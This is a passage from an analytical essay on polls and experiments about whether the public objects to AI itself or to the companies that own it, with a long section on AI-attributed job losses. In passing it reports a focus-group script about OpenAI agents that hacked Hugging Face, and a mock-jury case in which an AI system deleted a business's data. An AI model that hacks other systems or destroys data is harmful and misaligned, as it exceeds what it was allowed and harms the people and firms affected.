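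Over a shorter period, feelings about AI itself softened a little in the same series of polls. When Fox News asked people to describe AI in their own words, the share who called it dangerous or said they were afraid fell from 16% in 2023 to 10%, and the share who called it innovative or helpful doubled to 14%. Fear of big tech can evidently rise while fear of AI falls. But the 2019 figure for big tech predates ChatGPT, and the change since then may owe as much to social media as to AI. None of the categories that Fox News listed for people's descriptions concerned the companies.

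The USC survey also found big tech less trusted than government. On data centres, 71% of Americans didn't trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society, and 59% didn't trust the national government at all. Morning Consult's respondents put the two in the opposite order when the subject was using AI responsibly. Laughlin gives the balance of trust over distrust for 16 kinds of user:

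- Only three had a positive balance: respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5).
- Hospitals and other healthcare providers (−1), schools and universities (−3), people's own employers (−6) and banks (−7) came close to an even split.
- AI companies (−14) and large technology companies (−18) did worse.
- News organisations (−22), Hollywood (−27) and the federal government (−28) did worse still.

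Trust in AI depends heavily on who uses it, with a 44-point gap in the balance between the most and least trusted users. A hospital or university might well reassure some people who are put off by an AI company. It wouldn't win over most of them, because even hospitals fell just short of an even split, and use by the government would lower trust. Most of the government's score probably reflects a distrust of Washington that has little to do with AI, though respondents may also have pictured harmless software in hospitals and spying by the government.

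Americans seem to prefer that the government regulate AI rather than own it. AIPI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, reports in *AI Toplines* (2026) that 62% of 1,007 likely voters polled in June 2026 wanted the federal government to set safety standards, while 24% wanted the companies to set their own.

An academic survey came closer to holding the technology constant while varying who funds it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, that asked separately about industry and federal funding for AI research. Industry funding had 52% support and 24% opposition, while federal funding had 47% support and 32% opposition. If mistrust of companies were the main objection to AI, one would expect federal funding to be more popular. However, some respondents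 may have opposed federal funding because of the cost to taxpayers, not because they objected to government involvement in AI.

In the same survey, about 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 50% disagreed. This is a rough measure of the firmest objection to the technology itself. The questionnaire didn't mention companies at that point, but as with the questions about modified food, people who expect terrible harm can't easily set it aside when they answer. Eom and colleagues also found that 65% thought generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. A program can't pay damages, so many respondents probably meant whoever runs it. If so, even answers about "AI" may be partly about its makers.

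Rutgers asked about particular decisions, several of which public bodies usually make. Fewer than one person in ten would let AI have the final say, unsupervised, on parole, college admission, hiring, loans or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of such decisions altogether. AI companies don't decide who gets parole, and although people may distrust the software a parole board would buy, many seem to believe that a person should make the decision.

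Attitudes to AI also follow the politics of its owners. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while overall confidence stayed at 46%. The technology was the same for both parties, but Donald Trump had returned to the White House and the industry had grown closer to him. Axios and the Harris Poll found a similar change in their yearly survey of company reputations, where the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI grew from one point in 2024 to 12 in 2026. Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Trump administration, had a one-point gap and ranked 15th out of 100, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Party loyalty explains who is hostile to AI better than how many people are, since the two parties' shifts cancelled out.

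### Outside the United States

Morning Consult asks about ChatGPT in 28 countries, so its results can be used to compare how different publics view the same product and owner, which American polls can't do. Laughlin reported net trust scores of +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India and +55 in Brazil, but +22 in Germany, +18 in the United States, +11 in the United Kingdom and +3 in Canada. In the year to April 2026, the score rose in most of the countries shown and fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

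Nigeria and Canada have the same chatbot from the same Californian company, so neither the company nor the technology can explain the 77-point gap between them. Differences between the societies must matter, perhaps in how much people expect to gain from AI or how far they trust large institutions. Online panels in poorer countries probably exaggerate the gap, because they tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people.

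Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a spring 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, covering both AI and companies. About 55% trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The gap is in the same direction as the American one and somewhat smaller, but bias and data protection are different concerns.

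The index also shows that trust in government varies widely between countries, so a publicly owned AI might reassure people in one and alarm them in another. In Singapore, 81% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The average was 54%. The wording of the question matters here too. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 about regulating AI effectively, 44% trusted their government to do so and 47% didn't.

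Newer surveys suggest that hope and worry about AI are both growing. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide, and often the same people feel both. A press release from Ipsos' German office (2026) reported that most Germans use AI but don't trust it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports more optimism than concern across 37 countries in a Gallup survey, but high levels of worry in Western ones. The backlash is therefore mainly in rich Western countries, especially English-speaking ones.

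### The question pollsters haven't asked

None of these pollsters asked people whether they would object to the same AI system under a different owner. They varied the company's name, the institution using AI or the source of the money, without specifying the system. On 13 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans to rate the trustworthiness of the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). People who distrust those leaders might welcome a different owner or might want no AI at all, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

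Ipsos came a little closer to separating trust in AI from trust in its makers in 2026, when it added both AI chatbots and technology entrepreneurs to its yearly index of trustworthiness (Ipsos, 2026). Both are now rated on the same scale, but a person who rates both low may distrust them for separate reasons or for the same one.

Researchers who study what people write, rather than survey them, also have trouble separating trust in AI from trust in AI companies. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) sorted Reddit posts by whether they expressed trust or distrust in "generative AI models or companies", so a post attacking OpenAI and a post attacking chatbots would go into the same category.

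There is a gap in the evidence on whether the public would like a chatbot better if, for example, a library ran it, and the cause is probably commercial. Morning Consult sells brand tracking to companies, Blue Rose tests messages for political candidates, and campaign groups pay for figures on regulation. None of these clients needs to know how the public would feel about a chatbot run by a library.

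People with different complaints can give a pollster the same answer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to two people for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, their story on the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated that the government lets the companies "do whatever they want". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A well-behaved company, or a public one, might satisfy Stewart, but Theusch would still see self-driving trucks on the road.

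## What changes when researchers vary the message, the wording or the party to blame

A question about self-driving trucks owned by a public freight service would probably have brought out the difference between Stewart and Theusch. In experiments, researchers apply this idea to many people by randomly dividing them into groups and showing each group a slightly different version of the same description. This makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change in the description caused the difference. An ordinary poll that finds Google more popular than OpenAI can't show what caused the gap, because the two companies differ in many ways at once.

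To separate objections to the company from objections to the technology, researchers have to vary both the owner and the system. Suppose they describe an office that handles applications for housing aid and ask people whether they support the arrangement.

| | A company runs the office | A public agency runs the office |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 35% support | 50% support |
| Without AI | 55% support | 70% support |

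Replacing the company with the agency raises support by 15 points (the owner effect), from 35% to 50% with AI and from 55% to 70% without it. Removing the AI raises support by 20 points under either owner (the technology effect). In this example, people mind both the company and the AI, but they mind the AI slightly more.

Without the bottom row, the owner effect would be hard to interpret. The company does 15 points worse than the agency even when it uses no AI, so those points reflect a general preference for public agencies. Suppose the agency with AI had scored 65%. The gap between agency and company would then be 30 points with AI and 15 without it. The extra 15 points, which statisticians call an interaction, would measure resentment of companies specifically for using AI. People who think the backlash is aimed at the companies are in effect predicting an interaction.

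Both effects are also net figures. If 30% of people turned against an office because it used AI and 10% liked it more for the same reason, the technology effect would still be 20 points.

### Who makes the rules

No experiment described here fills all four boxes, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied something close to the owner. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of imaginary policies for AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each policy put either safety or innovation first, let either the government or technology firms make the rules, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

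People chose safety-first policies 12 points more often than innovation-first ones. They chose government rules only about three points more often than self-regulation by firms. On AI in the workplace they had no clear preference between the two, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

If people were mainly angry at the companies, we would expect them to care more about companies writing their own rules. People with low trust in technology firms were also no more likely than others to support regulation, while people who thought AI was risky were more likely to. But someone might want strict safety rules because firms run the systems. Lundgren and Tallberg varied who regulates AI, not who owns it, so their result is only modest evidence against the idea that people object to the companies.

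Blue Rose Research found in January 2026 that 69% of Americans agreed that a few technology firms shouldn't decide on their own how AI develops and what people use it for, while 17% disagreed. But the same concern had only a small effect when people had to weigh it against other features of a policy.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) makes the remaining comparison, between a person and an AI system under the same owner. The researchers described government tasks done either by people or by AI, and told some participants about drawbacks such as the difficulty of contesting an AI's decision. The government is responsible in every version, so dislike of companies can't explain any difference in the answers. But no version involves a company, so the study can't show whether people would react more strongly to a company's AI.

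### Messages for candidates

Political campaigns also run experiments to learn which arguments win votes. They keep most of the results private, and those they publish may not be typical. Blue Rose Research, working for America Is All In, tested messages for a candidate for governor and measured how much each one raised support for that candidate. It also gave each message a percentile, presumably relative to other messages it had tested.

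| Message, in brief | Rise in support (points) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| "People, not machines" should make important decisions about healthcare, jobs and legal rights | 1.9 | 95th |
| Protect people from AI scams, fake voices and deepfakes | 1.7 | 92nd |
| Don't let AI steal from artists or replace them | 1.3 | 69th |
| Put children's safety first and ban companion chatbots for them | 1.3 | 68th |
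| Stand up to Trump and "Big Tech billionaires", whose data centres raise bills and pollute the air | 0.6 | 30th |
| Stand up to Big Tech over data centres that shift costs onto communities | 0.6 | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | 0.4 | 20th |

The 1.3-point gap between the strongest message and the one about billionaires does not show that voters fear machines more than billionaires. The strongest message also criticizes corporate conduct, with a promise to stop corporations "hiding behind algorithms". The message about billionaires names Donald Trump and concerns electricity and pollution instead of medical or legal decisions. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

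The gap may also be partly noise. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), a memo on the same research, reports a margin of error of 1.3 points for all 5,428 respondents, and the margin for a smaller group that read one message would be wider. Another problem is that Blue Rose measured support for a candidate, not opinions of AI. A voter who already resents billionaires and supports the candidate would show no increase in support.

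A second Blue Rose Research report from the same month, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), seems to point the other way. It combined experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos and concluded that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The sample script warns that "mega-corporations" will fire everyone and keep the profits. It then promises anyone who loses their job to AI a guaranteed job, income protection of up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, all paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

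The two results are compatible if attacks on the rich work best alongside a promise of something valuable. The weak message about data centres offered only "common-sense guardrails". But the script combines a fear about the technology, an attack on its owners and a generous benefit, so it is unclear which of the three won the support.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked the report on other grounds. ITIF, a think tank that objects to what it calls "anti-technology, anti-business, populist propaganda", said there is no credible evidence for the script's claim, stated as fact, that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It also criticised a question that made people choose between helping American workers and giving incentives to technology companies that might profit while eliminating jobs. People chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that the question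 assumes a conflict between the two, so the answers can't show whether people see one. The objection to the script matters less for judging what persuades people, since a false claim can be persuasive, but the test partly measured their reaction to an alarming number.

Some politicians emphasise the owners anyway. Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain* (2026) examined 73 emails from 2026 in which Democratic politicians mentioned AI, and found that 63 presented it as a threat. The largest group, 26%, treated AI as an instrument of money, oligarchy and corruption, while only 12% focused on jobs. Campaign emails mostly go to people who have signed up for them, so a theme that moves few undecided voters may still suit that audience.

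Toscano and Stone tested public figures' own words, with the names removed. The most popular statement was Pope Leo XIV's, that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 60% agreed with it. 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man and installs "a rich and powerful elite". Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed.

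The Pope's statement is about how developers should behave, but AI enthusiasts could agree with it as readily as opponents. Hawley's statement blames AI itself for serving the elite, so people who agree with it could be objecting to the companies or to the technology. The statements also differ in length and tone, so this is more a comparison of quotations than a controlled test of one idea.

In a randomised experiment in the same survey, Toscano and Stone described a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions and asked whether that position would make people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for AI companies for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants that supply data centres, hurt candidates in the six states that the survey covered in depth, although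 Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about both.

All three positions concern how the law treats companies. The experiment did not test objections to the technology itself, for example by including a candidate who promised to keep companion chatbots away from children even when a charity ran them. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions about their own votes too literally, and their institute publicly opposes one of the positions it tested, the limits on state AI laws.

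These results concern brief messages, as does the Searchlight Institute's finding that messages hardly changed views of AI's effects on society. People may need more than a paragraph to change their minds.

### Warnings and a real incident

In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts about AI. The scripts made a longer argument, moving from present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to possible catastrophes and then to proposed rules.

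In July the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that executives' warnings created the public's fear, at least among conservatives. For the August sessions Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizable persuasive effect.

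The incident can prompt either objection. The August script also said the leading companies weren't taking safety seriously, so it encouraged people to blame the companies as well as the software.

Another change to the script had a clearer effect. The claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly in July because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they worried about children. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. That is an objection to the technology, but it is vague enough that listeners may have pictured different things, from a robot nurse to a company that won't let customers speak to a person.

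The focus groups had no randomly chosen comparison group, and Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. It also set out to find an effective case for safety rules, not to test whether one existed. Still, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation".

### Adding safeguards or facts

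The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) compares likely voters' views of the same data centre with and without safety guardrails. In June 2026, 57% would have kept a data centre with no AI-specific rules out of their community, and 21% would have allowed it. With guardrails, 38% would have kept it out and 47% would have allowed it.

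The 19-point fall suggests that a good deal of the opposition depends on whether there are rules. But mentioning the absence of rules makes it sound alarming, and the poll had no version of the question that didn't mention rules. The institute also campaigns for AI safety rules. The 38% who still objected may have had reasons that safety rules don't address, including noise and water use.

Consumer protection seems to have a similar appeal. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) compared approaches to building more data centres and found that the most appealing one protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage.

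The Rainey Center, a policy group, reported much larger shifts when it gave voters favourable information about data centres. Messages about water and power raised net support by 37 points, those about tax benefits by 36 and those about blue-collar jobs by 35. The group concluded that opposition rests on misinformation.

These shifts are much larger than the 1.9 points in Blue Rose's best result, but the two measures are very different. Net support rises two points for every person in a hundred who switches from opposition to support, so a 37-point shift could mean that 18 or 19 in every hundred switched. The Rainey Center also asked about the thing its messages had just praised, while Blue Rose asked about a candidate. People who hear one side of an argument often move towards it, whether or not their earlier view was based on a mistake. In a fairer test, people would also hear a local opponent's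 reply and be asked again a month later.

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) asked 2,702 registered voters about building data centres nationally, using two versions of the question. When the question mentioned AI, 35% were in favour and 55% against, compared with 37% and 51% when it mentioned only storing information and processing data. If half the sample saw each version, the four-point gap in opposition is about as large as the margin of error for such a comparison.

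### Describing AI as if it were a person

Luccioni and LaCroix worry that companies can avoid blame when a machine seems to act on its own. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like descriptions of AI change what people think of it. They recruited Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the answers of 815 who passed a reading test.

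Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. The human-like version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that strongly influence what people buy, while the other described companies using the systems to influence what people buy. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including some in which they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for a harm.

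The wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers. Making the company the subject of the sentence didn't noticeably change how responsible people thought the developer was. Hou and colleagues add that a small effect could still build up over years of reading such language, which a single session can't show.

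A further 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. On the question about society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it had not. Yet the developer's place in the ranking hardly moved. The articles seem to have worsened people's opinion of the technology without making them blame its developers more.

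That contrast is somewhat uncertain because the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and people who have just read three alarming articles may guess what the researchers expect. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of that shift. And participants who had already ranked a company at the top couldn't show extra anger at it by ranking it higher.

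### When nobody can blame the machine

Blame for AI may depend less on how people describe it than on whether they think it has a mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found across three studies that people who perceived AI as having a mind were more likely to blame it for moral wrongs. Joo warned that AI could become a scapegoat for the people and companies involved.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame when an AI system can't legally be at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed someone with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company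 that deployed it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again.

At first 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in about 40% of the verdicts on the manuscript and 37% of those on the deleted data, the two cases the researchers had written so that the company helped cause the harm. In the other two cases the shares were 16% and 10%. Whether jurors blamed the AI therefore depended partly on the company's involvement.

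The AI's share of the blame didn't simply pass to the company when the AI was removed from the case. Three jurors gave the same initial verdict on the manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then revised it in different ways.

| Revised verdict | Victim (%) | Company (%) | User (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes all of the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 |
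| Everyone takes some, in proportion to their earlier share | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Victim and user take all of it, and some of the company's share too | 25 | 30 | 45 |

In 71 (73%) of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. Many of those jurors, like the one in the middle row, had only scaled up everyone else's share. If we count only increases beyond that scaling, blame moved to the victim or user in 27% of the verdicts.

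Two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters that generative AI systems should be responsible for their decisions, but not all of them mean the company. Some jurors clearly did. One wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, its creator "should bear the burden". Another gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company hadn't been directly involved. Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly liable, partly because users usually have less money to pay a victim.

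Nguyen and colleagues, unlike Joo, found at most a weak link between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it. But they asked jurors about the AI systems they use every day, not the one in the case, which had deleted the data. A person can think of ChatGPT as a tool and still imagine that system as a reckless employee.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, every juror learned at this stage that the AI couldn't be at fault. No comparison group divided the blame twice without hearing anything new, so we can't tell how many jurors would have changed their verdicts anyway. The cases also gave jurors reasons to blame the other parties. For instance, the man who lost his data had ignored two emails recommending backups. And a juror who thought nobody should let an AI system delete files could express that view only by assigning someone a percentage of the fault.

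## Who or what is "taking jobs"

Nguyen and colleagues made their jurors divide the fault among named parties. People who say that AI is "taking jobs" don't have to do that, and they can mean at least three different things:

- Employers choose to cut staff when they could have used the same software differently. This supports a conduct objection, because another employer might choose differently.
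- The software makes the work unnecessary, whatever the employer wants. This supports a technology objection, at least from people who want the work as well as the wage.
- The owners keep the gains. This supports a conduct objection even where nobody loses a job, because the owners could share the money.

All three can be true of the same office, and some arithmetic shows how they fit together.

### Ten clerks and a rival

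Suppose a firm processes insurance claims for one large client. Its ten clerks each work 40 hours a week and earn $60,000 a year, for a total of $600,000. The firm then pays $50,000 a year for an AI program that does 40% of their work equally well. That leaves 240 of the original 400 hours of work a week, which the firm can cover in several ways.

| What the firm does | Clerks | Hours a week | Pay each | Yearly cost |
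|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the program | 10 | 40 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Cuts four posts | 6 | 40 | $60,000 | $410,000 |
| Shortens the week on full pay | 10 | 24 | $60,000 | $650,000 |
| Shortens the week and takes the program's price out of wages | 10 | 24 | $55,000 | $600,000 |

Cutting four posts saves $190,000 a year, while keeping everyone on full pay for a three-day week costs $50,000 more than before. The program frees the same 160 hours in every row except the first, and management decides whether that time becomes profit for the owners or days off for the clerks. A clerk who loses her post can fairly say that her employer cut it and that the program made 160 hours of work unnecessary. Those hours would be unnecessary even if the clerks owned the firm.

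If the client had two-thirds more claims to process, the firm could keep all ten clerks on a full week and handle the extra work at the same cost per claim as a firm that had cut four posts. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, argues similarly in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that AI automates tasks, not jobs. He says the result depends on whether workers move to more valuable tasks, whether demand grows and whether employers "decide to take the savings".

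Suppose the client pays $660,000 a year, which used to leave a profit of $60,000. A rival buys the same program, cuts four clerks and offers to do the work for $500,000, which would still leave it a profit of $90,000. At that price, the firm with the three-day week would lose $150,000 a year, and a firm that refused to buy the program would lose $100,000.

If the generous firm matched the rival and made no profit, it could spend at most $450,000 on wages. It could pay all ten clerks $45,000 each for a three-day week, or pay seven of them their old salary for a longer week. If all ten stayed, each would earn 25% less per year but 25% more per hour. The limit would be the same if the clerks bought the firm and ran it as a cooperative.

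Competition can make an objection to a company's conduct look like an objection to the technology, because changing the owner of one firm doesn't save the four jobs. But if a union agreement or a law held both firms to the shorter week, neither could undercut the other, and the client would go on paying roughly what it used to. The complaint is then about the terms on which firms compete, which is close to what Ted Chiang meant by a fear of capitalism. Those terms are harder to fix than one bad employer, especially if the next rival is abroad.

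Competition also affects who gains. If more firms cut staff and underbid each other, the price falls towards $410,000, and the client gets most of the saving. Owners keep it only where competition is weak, and those firms could most easily afford to keep their staff. An employer whose profit margins are growing is therefore hard to believe when it says that competition forced the cuts.

### Layoffs that employers credit to AI

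Since 2023 the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted the job cuts that US employers announce and blame on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports its figures for May and October. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports the November figure, from the latest count, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals for all cuts.

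| Month in 2026 | Cuts credited to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40 |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3 |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28 |

From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, so AI's share of the total rose. The AI figure is small compared with ordinary turnover, since American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a normal month.

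A sixteenfold rise in one month can't reflect a change in what software is able to do. Much of the November jump probably comes from the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble, which announced that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply staff by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had more announced cuts than any other state. The count therefore puts a four-year plan into a single month. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, sees a wider change in who cites AI, from mostly technology companies to consumer goods makers and insurers that tie it to long-term plans.

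The count also depends on employers' honesty, because it records the reasons companies give in their announcements and nobody checks them independently (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market firm Lightcast, told the magazine that the data showed no replacement of workers "en masse". Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, also think that some of these layoffs were AI-washing.

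Companies may want to credit AI for job cuts because it makes the cuts look like progress to investors, or avoid mentioning it because so many people now dislike it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs that October, he attributed the cuts to the company's culture and said AI wasn't really behind them yet. The tiny figure for October 2026 might mean that fewer companies were replacing people with AI, or that fewer were willing to say so.

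Challenger has an answer to the charge that AI is an excuse for layoffs. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". Dismissed workers may not care which happened, but it affects what they could ask for. If a company cut their jobs to pay for chips, the work still exists and somebody could pay them to do it. If a program now does the work, they could ask only for money or different work.

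The spending also creates jobs for other people. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, and in the same note estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few dismissed office workers could take them.

### Jobs that nobody advertised

A firm can go from ten clerks to six without dismissing anyone by waiting for four to leave, and no count of layoffs will include the lost jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that prepares workers for AI. The study found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar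 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The size of the gap depends on the trend that researchers choose. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier estimate by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, covered a similar group of office industries. It extended their steady 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year and found a gap twice as large as the institute's later figure. Levanon allowed that even a cautious reading would leave two million jobs missing, which is still more than the later figure.

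Neither figure shows that AI is the cause. The November study says that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring may also have contributed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) noted that the office industries began losing jobs long before AI threatened wider losses. RAISE US also has a stake in the matter. It raises money to retrain people, which gives it a reason to think that many will need retraining. However, its partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Kelly Education, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm its backers do.

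Payroll records give better evidence that the software is taking jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks.

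The researchers controlled for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Over-hiring or higher borrowing costs would tend to make a company cut back on accountants and receptionists alike, so they can't easily explain a gap between occupations inside the same company. But firms may have over-hired young programmers in particular. The result also held when the researchers left out technology firms.

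New graduates seem to have suffered too. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were initially five percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

The young people in these studies have no obvious company to blame, because nobody dismissed them or told them that a program had their job. A manager who leaves a junior post empty doesn't have to explain it to anyone, and may not think of it as a decision about AI. An applicant who gets no reply to fifty letters can't say which firm wronged her, so she might naturally blame AI in general. This may help explain why concern has grown so much among adults under 30.

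There is also evidence for the claim that owners keep the gains from AI while workers keep their jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations using records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations that used it most, real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok concluded that firms were taking the benefits of AI by holding down pay, and estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

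Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, so they have little reason to favour critics of capital. But they measured pay rather than profits, so their results don't show that anyone gained from AI. Pay losses were largest for the bottom quarter of earners, at 10.7%. Low-paid Americans had just had unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and a return to normal would look much the same in the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found instead that firms changed how many people they employed more than they changed pay. Both findings could be right if a loss of junior jobs doesn't show up in the average for a whole occupation, but at present the evidence that employers hire fewer young people is stronger than the evidence that they underpay everyone else.

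### What executives forecast and what people expect

Executives usually forecast job losses as something that AI will do. Amodei did this when he warned about half of entry-level office jobs, as did Jim Farley, the head of Ford, when he predicted in 2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Ford employs thousands of such workers, so Farley was partly describing a decision he would make himself.

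In consultants' forecasts, the number of workers displaced depends heavily on employers. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast organisations adopt automation and how that changes the demand for workers, and the software could be the same at both ends. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, although only about one in seven of the displaced workers could move to a new job with little or no retraining.

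In April 2025 Pew reported that 64% of US adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% thought it would lead to more. Workers were less pessimistic about their own prospects. Two months earlier, Pew had found that 32% of them expected AI to leave them with fewer job opportunities in the long run.

Far fewer say they have already lost a job to AI. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether this had happened to them since 2023. About 3% said yes and 95% said no, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Roughly 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had won a promotion they connected with AI.

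If three per cent held for everyone in work, that would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times the 214,000 or so cuts that Challenger's firm has recorded since 2023. Employers must be leaving out many cases, or workers must be blaming AI for many losses it didn't cause. A few careless answers can also skew the result a lot when so few people say yes. The survey also can't count jobs that people never heard about.

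### Whom people blamed before

Americans rarely blamed machines for the decline of factory work. In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, the political scientist Diana Mutz (2021) studied the public's tendency to blame foreign trade, although most economists think automation eliminated more of the jobs. Nicole Wu, in *Misattributed Blame?*, used a 2016 election survey to show that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and want less immigration. These workers seem to have reacted to the threat of automation by resisting trade and immigration.

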